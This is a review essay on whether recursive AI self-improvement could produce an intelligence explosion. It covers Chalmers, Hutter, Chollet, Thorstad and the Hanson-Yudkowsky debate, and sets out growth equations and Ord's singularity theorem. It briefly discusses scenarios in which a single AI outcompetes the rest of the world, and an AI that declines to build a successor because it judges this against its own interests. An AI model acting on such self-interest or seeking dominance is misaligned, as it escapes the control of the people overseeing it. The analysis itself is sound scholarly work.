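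The second premise depends on creating AI by an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because improving how people conceive doesn't make their children geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. Programming, machine learning and simulated evolution are better candidates, because engineers can nearly always improve a program or extend its training. Companies build today's AI by machine learning, so this premise looks fairly safe.

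The third premise contains the difficult step in Good's argument. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its makers. If it can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same, intelligence will eventually pass any level. This requires each gain in intelligence to bring at least an equal gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*. With steady gains of 10%, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations. If each gain is only half the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, however many generations follow.

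The thesis only has to hold for one kind of AI, for long enough to reach superintelligence. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains would converge on a limit, and Chalmers answered that his definitions require every gain to be at least a fixed size. That answer is logically correct, but it leaves room to doubt that machines will keep making gains of that size. Chalmers accepted that the whole argument "may turn largely on those issues" and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentaries had concentrated on the thesis.

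A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect that. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the brain can absorb only a limited amount. Chalmers suggested that AI design might differ from teaching in both respects. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't make an explosion likely.

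Chalmers restates the argument so that it doesn't depend on intelligence being a single thing. He starts with any ability that helps an AI build systems with more of that ability, such as programming. He adds a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first, such as scientific reasoning. An explosion in programming ability would then lead to one in scientific reasoning. This version could also fail if the second ability doesn't rise with the first. An AI might become a superb programmer without getting much better at making peace or running a country.

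### What could stop it

A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. Some are circumstances, such as a nuclear war, a nanotechnology accident, or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motives. People might not want to build AI+, or governments might use law, money or force to prevent it. An AI+ might decline to build a successor because its designers made it reluctant or because it concluded that a successor would not be in its interests.

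Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, though they might not prevent one for long. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not block the research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

Including shortages on this list makes the conclusion easier to defend but less informative. If an AI+ could design a better successor but had no electricity to run it, Chalmers's argument would still be sound, but there would be no explosion. Several of the objections below concern such shortages, and they bear on whether an explosion will happen even where they don't challenge the premises.

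### Thinking faster and thinking better

Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. He calls a runaway rise in processing speed a *speed explosion* and traces the idea to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If AIs doubled computing speed every two years of their own subjective time, each doubling would take half as much calendar time as the last. If physics allowed it, this would lead to a finite-time singularity, with speed becoming infinite after four years.

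In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who works on the mathematics of ideal decision-making, asked what anyone would notice during an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of minds living inside a computer. If the minds and their surroundings all ran twice as fast, nothing would change for them except that the outside world would seem to slow down. If the extra computing power went into adding more minds, no individual would become more intelligent. The society as a whole might, since an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter saw no clear link between the number of people making a decision and its quality. A mind does gain if it speeds up while its surroundings don't, because it can think longer about each observation. But it also gets less new information for each hour of thought, so the benefit may have a limit.

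In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers. People outside could record events and replay them in slow motion for a while, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. In an outward explosion, more and more matter turns into computers, and people outside would have to compete with the machines for resources or flee. Hutter concluded that even if an intelligence explosion took place, both insiders and outsiders might never observe it.

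Chalmers replied that some processes would probably not speed up, so the insiders would have something to compare themselves with, and that better algorithms would visibly change the quality of thought. He also argued that speed might be enough, since a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. Vinge's fast-thinking dog never has a human insight, but Chalmers's example starts with geniuses. Hutter's distinction therefore doesn't refute the conclusion, though it does mean that faster computers alone are not evidence of greater intelligence.

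Hutter also thought an explosion implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. Goertzel's 2026 account begins with the case Hutter doubted, an AGI that rewrites its own software on the computers it already has. Hutter gave little argument for his opinion, and Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate that software could still improve a great deal.

Hutter's discussion of a ceiling is more careful. A measure he helped to develop scores every possible agent between 0 and 1 for how well it achieves its goals across a huge range of environments. A perfect agent, which he calls AIXI, gets the top score, though no real computer could run it. Nothing can score higher, just as nobody can beat a perfect chess player. The scale also affects what counts as an explosion. A program that improves from 0.998 to 0.999 has hardly changed, but plotting 1/(1 − *I*), where *I*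 is its score, shows a doubling from 500 to 1,000. A predicted thousandfold rise in intelligence therefore means little without a specified scale.

Hutter doubted that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence but could not rule it out. That limit excludes infinite intelligence, which the hypothesis doesn't require, and leaves open how far intelligence could exceed that of the best human.

### Chollet on surroundings and self-improving science

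François Chollet created Keras, a widely used tool for building neural networks, and co-founded the ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles. He objects that people who expect an explosion misunderstand what intelligence is. Early readers knew his November 2017 essay as "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", but his website lists it as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", a much weaker claim. Yudkowsky answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

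Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He argues that intelligence is specialized, so an octopus is good at the problems of being an octopus, as a human is at those of being human. If he is right, nobody could rank machines above or below people in general intelligence, and all three of Chalmers's premises would lose their meaning.

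The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this use of the theorem, which he called trivial because it concerns random problems. Real problems contain patterns, a difference Yudkowsky illustrates with coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works for one particular coin, while a rule that keeps a running count of heads and tails can learn the bias of any coin. A person can also spot a repeating sequence, such as heads-tails-tails, which the counting rule misses. Each of these predictors handles more kinds of pattern than the one before, and the premises require no more generality than that, so the theorem doesn't make an explosion less likely.

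Chollet's argument about surroundings is better. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive long. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human intelligence, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago had no books to learn from. Improving only the brain, he argues, is like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the factory to produce more. He adds that people with extraordinary IQs don't have extraordinary power over the world. If he is right, the third premise fails, because a more intelligent designer in the same surroundings would not design much better machines.

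Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience, but not that it needs a lot. People built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and the program AlphaGo Zero overtook them in three days by playing against itself. The smartest humans also have much the same brains as everyone else, so we can't infer much from their achievements about what a very different mind could do. Yudkowsky asks why Chollet's argument doesn't also prove that humans can't outdo chimpanzees. Chalmers answered similar objections by saying that an AI's builders could give it a body and a society to live in.

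These replies make it unlikely that surroundings limit intelligence to the human level, but they are less convincing about speed. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, and nobody can simulate a chip factory or a drug trial that well.

Chollet makes the related argument that whole civilisations, not individuals, build AI. No human could single-handedly build a mind greater than their own, so he expects that no AI could either. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online. Adding brains doesn't add ability in proportion, so one better mind might outdo a very large group. Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but still have to wait for their computers. He guesses that they would progress much faster, but perhaps only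 50 times faster, so even he allows that waiting for computers might use up 95% of the gain from faster thinking. He also guesses that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up today's researchers at most fivefold.

Chollet's last argument is that the loop already exists. Scientists use science to build better tools, which help them do more science, yet progress has been steady rather than explosive. He judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, although the resources going into science had grown exponentially. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he agreed that recursive self-improvement is real but said it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

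Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't have to produce linear progress, since the world economy is one and has grown exponentially. He added that they run at very different speeds, citing the chain of neutrons in a nuclear bomb. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but he blamed human bureaucracies and said he would not expect a single unified AI to have the same trouble. MIRI's reply gives no evidence for that expectation. Chollet's claim also has a weakness, since physics has no agreed unit of progress. His view that mathematics was advancing no faster than in 1920 now looks doubtful after the run of AI-assisted proofs in November 2026. His argument makes a sudden explosion less likely, but it doesn't rule out one in which machines also take over the work that holds science back.

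### Thorstad on growth

Thorstad grants far more than Chollet does. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects mainly to the third premise, the rise from AI+ to superintelligence, though some of the obstacles he describes could also delay the step from human-level AI to AI+.

Thorstad starts with the burden of proof. Growth that stays fast over many orders of magnitude is rare, so he gives the hypothesis a low probability until someone produces very strong evidence. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the world has a little over eight billion people as 2026 ends.

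This objection lowers the probability of Bostrom's version of the claim much more than that of Chalmers's, because Bostrom's is more extraordinary. In one model in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, intelligence rises a thousandfold in under eighteen months, whereas Chalmers allows decades. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would rise a thousandfold in twenty years. That would satisfy Chalmers without any increase in the percentage growth rate, though Thorstad considers even this steady growth a very strong assumption.

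Thorstad next argues that good ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. If AI research follows the same pattern, each generation of machines will find the next improvement harder to make, and proportionality will fail.

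Earlier work partly answers Thorstad, though no published reply addresses him as directly as MIRI's addresses Chollet. Yudkowsky had argued that human research slows down partly because scientists, unlike AIs, can't copy what they know. Thorstad accepts this but says the main cause is that the easier ideas have already been found. Chalmers expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods, which would give them new ideas to explore.

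The chip example also partly supports the case for an intelligence explosion. Chips kept improving exponentially because companies spent much more on research. Harder problems slow progress only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to compensate. In an intelligence explosion, that effort would grow too, since each generation of AI would supply more or better researchers. Thorstad has found a serious reason for doubt, but whether it is decisive depends on how fast problems get harder compared with how fast research effort grows, which economists have tried to measure.

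Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits apply mainly to the words "soon after". Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and a delay in any of them could hold up the rest. Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet also applies here. He argues that intelligent agents often find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy is still growing and did not run out of wheat centuries ago. He adds that a process can be limited and still be overwhelming, as a supernova is. But the economy grows only a few per cent a year even as it gets round its bottlenecks, so Thorstad's objection makes a rise within months much less likely and a rise over decades only a little less likely.

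Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This is a problem for Loosemore and Goertzel, who rely on faster hardware whenever better software looks too difficult.

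This evidence is weak because it depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each time. Thorstad invites proponents to suggest measures that rise exponentially, and the odds of winning are such a measure. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. The survey shows that more hardware doesn't guarantee proportionately more intelligence, but it can't establish how intelligence will grow.

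Thorstad's most effective criticism is of the evidence for proportionality. Chalmers's main example was that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed ("a computer and nothing of importance"). Thorstad replies that this is one case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains would continue over dozens of generations. The example also confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer, and it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything. Chalmers had already admitted in 2012 that he had no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible. Without the Turing example, the third premise has very little direct support, though it could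 still be true.

Bostrom's argument holds up somewhat better. He models AI's rate of improvement as the skilled effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the next improvement is. He expects recalcitrance to stay low because an AI could make gains such as reading whole libraries or moving to better hardware. Thorstad finds such gains plausible but sees no reason why they would continue until the AI is superintelligent. Bostrom also considers a case in which computers double in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, and compares the pace with the historical record. Thorstad replies that effort actually rose enormously. This doesn't refute Bostrom's model, since he introduces the case with the word "suppose", but it removes the historical support for the model's most explosive version.

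### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one system could pull ahead

Chalmers's three premises, even if true, don't settle who would control the result. One AI in one laboratory might leave everybody else behind, or thousands of companies might improve together. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on their blogs in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints both exchanges.

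Hanson accepts that change could become extremely fast. According to Hutter, Hanson estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began, and has doubled every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Another such jump might cut the doubling time to a month or even a week. But he doubts the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team builds an AI that improves itself until it can outcompete the rest of the world.

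To test the idea, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps them secret until it can dominate most industries. He thought the closest real case was the team led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which deliberately used its own tools to improve its tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came to dominate an industry. Hanson concluded that a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

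Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left the inventors' brains unchanged, as did writing and science, although those two sped up discovery. He argued that an AI that rewrote its own code would be improving the inventor, and every gain would go into making the next one, so past growth rates would be a poor guide to the future. Hanson called this a new and untested theory, and said it fitted history badly. Few early farmers could write, for instance, so writing can hardly explain the growth that farming brought. He added that the power to change one's own design doesn't bring the wisdom to change it well.

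Hanson listed conditions that help one competitor pull far ahead, including secrets that don't leak, designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and little need for outside suppliers. He thought leaks had become more common over time. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, but when farming spread, perhaps half of the change came from neighbours copying the farmers. The first industrial regions gained only a modest lead, because they needed the rest of the economy and others could imitate them.

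In 2011 Yudkowsky compared AI projects to separate species, because they wrote their own code and borrowed little from one another. The comparison is less accurate now. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and their rivals built on it. It is now the design behind most leading language models. AI companies also depend on outside suppliers for chips. Yudkowsky's case is stronger for an AI that does its own research inside one company, because nobody would have to publish its findings.

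Hanson also compared minds to cities, which improve gradually because nobody understands all their parts well enough to redesign them at once. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that an AI wouldn't need one great insight if it could make thousands of small improvements quickly. This answers the comparison, but one system would still have to find those thousands of improvements faster than everyone else combined.

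Hanson's evidence makes a single winner less likely but doesn't rule it out, and he said there was a small chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody should work on it. His argument is much less reassuring about speed, because an economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

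## Equations for self-improvement: when growth speeds up and when it fades

Chalmers's proportionality thesis and Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find disagree about how much faster AI will improve once a more capable AI is doing the work. One equation covers both views. Let A stand for the AI's capability, however someone chooses to measure it. Then

growth in A per year = k × A^r

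where k sets the pace and A^r means A raised to the power r. If doubling A exactly doubles the yearly gain, r is 1. If doubling A more than doubles the gain, r is above 1, and if it less than doubles the gain, r is below 1.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 10% a year, so that k is 0.1. The value of r then makes an enormous difference:

| r | First three doublings (years) | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Becomes infinite |
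|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 20, 40 | 9,990 years | never |
| 0.5 | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 | 612 years | never |
| 1 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 | 69 years | never |
| 1.5 | 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 | 19.4 years | year 20 |
| 2 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 9.99 years | year 10 |

When r is below 1, progress continues but its percentage rate falls. An AI that has become 100 times as capable improves by only 1% a year if r is 0.5. If r is 1, it still improves by 10% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth, and if r is 2, it improves by 1,000% a year. Under this kind of equation, progress never stops completely, even if r is negative, but that results from the choice of formula and isn't evidence that AI has no ceiling.

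The date on which the curve becomes infinite comes from adding up the doubling times. When r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, which never exceeds ten years. For other values of r, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, that multiplier is below 1, and infinitely many shrinking terms add up to a finite total. To get a general formula, divide the climb into tiny gains instead of doublings. A gain of size dA takes dA/(k × A^r) years, and adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

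date of infinity = 1 / (k × (r − 1) × A₀^(r−1))

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones derive the same date with slightly different symbols. They also distinguish two kinds of explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite by a fixed date, which is a finite-time singularity. The equation above can't produce Type I, because growth is Type II whenever r exceeds 1.

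Using the equation doesn't require believing that output will become infinite. Trammell and Korinek point out in *Economic growth under transformative AI* that physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. The important question is whether progress could follow the equation's curve for a while, until it runs short of something like land or energy.

### Why the exponent might be above 1

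In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) gave an early reason to expect explosive growth. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, as when one discovery halves the work of sorting a list and another gets twice the computation out of the same circuits. If humans add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially. If computers produce the knowledge themselves, at a rate proportional to their speed, that speed becomes infinite in a finite time (a finite-time singularity).

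Moravec thought the first assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. So he weakened it, and was surprised to find that his equations still produced a singularity even when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge. The singularity disappeared when computing power grew in proportion to knowledge.

In a late-1999 email thread, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating more and more computers and people would waste effort. The reply was that the more serious problem with such exercises was that they were trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

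Economists did already have a model with both of Finney's effects in it. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes it as

percentage growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

where A is now the stock of ideas and R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time A doubles, the same researchers achieve only about 71% of their previous percentage growth.

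With a fixed number of researchers, this becomes the first equation with r equal to 1 − β, which is always below 1, so progress fades. In practice, progress has continued because the number of researchers has risen, as in Thorstad's example of the chip industry. If λ is 1, Jones calculates that β was about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. In this model, long-run growth depends on population growth, because people are the only source of researchers.

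AI could remove that dependence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lays out the substitution. Suppose AI can do research as well as people can, and let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The number of researchers is then C × A, where C is the amount of compute. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

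growth in A per year = constant × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With a fixed human workforce, the exponent was 1 − β. It is now 1 − β + λ, because every gain in efficiency also adds researchers. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 1.25, and progress that would have faded becomes explosive even though the supply of chips never changes. The exponent passes 1 when λ is larger than β. If λ is 1, the exponent is 1.8 if AI software resembles chips, but −1 if AI software resembles the whole economy, in which case there is no explosion.

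Economists usually express this threshold in terms of the ratio λ/β, called the *returns to research*. This is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion requires a ratio above 1, and several groups have tried to estimate the ratio from past data.

In this model, the quantity of AI labour explodes. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion and says that modelling an intelligence explosion remains to be done. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent if that were more productive. That is reasonable as long as AI can already do all of the research, which is an assumption of the model.

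### When machines can't do everything, or can't do it all at once

Aghion and his co-authors consider whether ideas would be as hard for AI to find as they are for people. One reason research slows down is that each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can contribute. An AI that could take in far more of the existing literature might escape this problem. The other reason, which Thorstad gives, is that the easy ideas have already been found, and a better researcher "would not change what is in the pond". Historical values of β reflect both causes, so using them for AI may be somewhat too pessimistic, but nobody knows by how much.

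In some of Aghion and colleagues' models, partial automation can be enough for a singularity if plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. (Jones later marked the last step of their proof as wrong, and credited Trammell with a correct one.) If the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, machines have to replace people in all of them, because otherwise the scarce human work determines the pace of growth. Even a superintelligence might do little for the economy if some essential physical process hardly improved. Economic growth has not accelerated since the Second World War, although computers have become roughly 100 billion times faster.

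In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a more explosive conclusion by linking several fields of research. Advances in one field help the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

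These models assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, even though Jones's λ reduces the benefit of adding more. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks this assumption is wrong. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in several rounds. Sandberg and Shulman made a similar point about very large teams.

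The number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on the tools for dividing their work and combining the results, which Trammell calls parallelization technology. If these tools improve as fast as the population of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly but still faster than the technology under study, the explosion happens later. If they improve more slowly than that technology, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks automated research will probably still produce an explosion, but says hardly anyone has studied how quickly these tools improve.

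### Solomonoff's example, with and without a minimum time

Trammell's factory can't improve in ten minutes partly because each round of improvement takes time. The equations above leave out this delay. They treat improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next one.

Solomonoff's speed explosion, from a 1985 article, shows why this matters. In Ord's simplified version, AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, then one year to double it again, then six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite at year four.

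Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because someone has to manufacture and test the new chips:

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 years | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 years | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times |
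| 6 years | – | 8,192 times |

The two versions are identical for the first three and three-quarter years. After that, the version with a minimum keeps doubling every three months, which is sixteenfold growth every year. This growth is exponential, so it never reaches infinity.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) contains a more careful model. Solomonoff supposed that people spend a fixed sum each year on AI computer scientists, that computers get cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, and that human effort alone halves the cost every four years. If each year's budget could buy, at starting prices, as much research capacity as the whole human field, the model reaches infinity in under five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, more than 21. Cutting the budget by 90%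 roughly doubles the wait because most of the growth comes from the feedback loop rather than the money.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity either. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and that the weakest part of his own equations was the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. He forecast instead that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

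### Ord's theorem

Ord's paper, published in August 2026, generalises the point about the three-month minimum. He calls the time needed to go once around the loop the *generation time*. If the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is finite at every date, however large the gains become.

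The difference from the continuous equation can be very large. With r = 2 and k = 1, a continuous curve that starts at 1 becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the AI instead needs a full year to produce each successor, capability after each of the first five years is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The growth rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential, but capability never becomes infinite.

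A singularity is still possible if the generation time itself shrinks. According to Ord's Singularity Theorem, capability becomes infinite by a fixed date if, and only if, two conditions hold together:

1. The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the *Zeno condition*, after the ancient puzzle about taking infinitely many steps in a finite time.
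2. The gains from all the generations, added together, exceed every finite level. This is the *boundlessness condition*.

The proof is short. If the first condition fails, the AI completes only finitely many generations before any given date. If the second fails, its capability stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many generations. If both hold, the AI completes infinitely many generations before a certain date, and its capability passes every fixed level by then.

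A singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total, so it isn't enough for them to shrink towards zero. If generations take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total eventually exceeds any number of years, and there is no singularity. If they take 1 year, then ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the total is two years. The size of each gain matters surprisingly little, because capability can rise by the same amount every time, or even by slowly shrinking amounts, and still become infinite in a finite time if the generation times shrink quickly enough.

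Ord illustrates this with two extreme processes. In the first, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* of a year, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, but the *n*th generation adds only 1/*n* to A. Only the second has a singularity, becoming infinite after about a century. But if both start at 1, then after four generations, or a little over two years, the second has reached about 3, while the first has reached a number with more than 600 digits.

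So the word "singularity" is a poor guide to which process would be more dangerous. Ord warns that his result doesn't make self-improvement safe. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace, and governments and safety researchers would have much less time to respond.

The theorem does change what people should expect from an explosion. In the first equation, super-exponential growth always led to a singularity. Some continuous equations avoid this, such as one in which the yearly gain is proportional to A × log A, which could happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as the research community grew. Kurzweil preferred this form because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But only a very narrow range of continuous equations behaves this way. When Moravec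 (2003) squared the logarithm in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the singularity came back. Once the model includes generation time, growth that is super-exponential but never infinite becomes the normal case. A singularity such as the one in the six-year simulation would then require generation times that shrink towards zero.

Self-improvement loops seem very unlikely to keep getting shorter without limit, because an AI has to do at least some computing to produce and check a successor, and computing takes time. Ord gives examples of loops that take decades (replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips), months (improving the main training run of a model) and seconds (rewriting the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools). He does not measure the minimum time for any of them. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system,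 so they would soon run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit from a different model. He compares how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, gains amplify from one development cycle to the next, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear fission. Extra money or compute speeds up progress but doesn't change the ratio, which limits the amplification. At a ratio of 2, for example, the effect of a small gain at most doubles in each cycle, however much research is done.

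Burtsev's model also bears on the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether one project would pull ahead. Suppose there are two companies, and each gain at one leads to 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.5 at the other, through published papers, shared tools or departing staff. Neither company could sustain an explosion alone, because 0.7 is below 1, but the two together could, because each gain leads to 1.2 further gains across the industry.

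### The phases of an explosion

If generation times do have a minimum, Ord thinks an explosion might go through four phases, which he numbers from zero:

- **Phase 0:** Humans do the research and capability grows exponentially at their pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. The growth rate climbs, so progress is super-exponential.
- **Phase 2:** The generation time reaches its minimum. Progress is exponential again, but at machine speed.
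- **Phase 3:** Capability approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens.

Suppose each generation is 50% more capable than the last. If a generation takes a year, capability grows by 50% a year. If the time falls to a month, capability grows about 130-fold a year. Growth accelerates only in phase 1, and how much it accelerates depends on how far the generation time falls. Ord assumes here that each generation brings the same percentage gain. If ideas get harder to find, the gains shrink and growth in phase 2 is slower than exponential.

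The ceiling in phase 3 could be far below the greatest intelligence physics allows. Progress might stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, for lack of data about things people rarely write down, or because of some weakness in the AI that started the process. If Ord is right about the variety of ceilings, two explosions starting from different systems might end at quite different levels. Writers on the subject sometimes assume instead that an explosion ends in something close to perfect rationality.

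### False singularities

All these equations need a number for A, but there is no agreed way to measure intelligence. The choice of measure can change the shape of the curve. In chess, for example, progress is linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of winning. Progress can therefore be super-exponential on one scale but not on another. Switching between a scale and its logarithm neither adds nor removes a singularity, however, because if one goes to infinity by a certain date, so does the other.

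Other pairs of measures disagree even about that. If an AI fails at 10% of its tasks and its failure rate falls by two percentage points a year, the rate reaches zero after five years. Over the same period, the average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and then to infinity in year five. The second measure looks like an intelligence explosion, but the AI has only stopped making mistakes on one set of tasks. Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where the original mathematics contained a singularity that physicists eventually traced to their choice of coordinates.

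Ord's warning applies to one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, the *time horizon*. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete. This length has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. It could in principle become infinite if an AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, even if the AI still learned more slowly than a person or lacked originality. Efficiency, the A in most economic models, has a similar weakness, because unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically.

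### Why measurements can't settle which equation is right

Each model's predictions follow from the form of feedback it assumes. If the yearly gain is proportional to A^r, then r determines the pattern of growth. But nobody has shown that the gain is proportional to a power of A, or that r would stay the same while AI became a thousand times more capable. In Burtsev's model, rising difficulty can end a period of real amplification, which a model fitted to the early years would not predict.

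Growth measurements can also wrongly suggest that a singularity is coming. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, the standard equation would put r above 1 and predict a singularity. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would be finite at every date. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out a singularity, because it depends on how the feedback behaves at all higher levels of capability. He still counts an r above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 as evidence against it.

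Small errors in the exponent also matter near the threshold. In Moravec's version of the equation, an exponent of 1.01 gives a singularity at time 100, while an exponent of exactly 1 never gives one. Yet at time 5, when capability has grown about 150-fold, the two curves differ by only 14%. No existing measure of intelligence is accurate enough to tell them apart.

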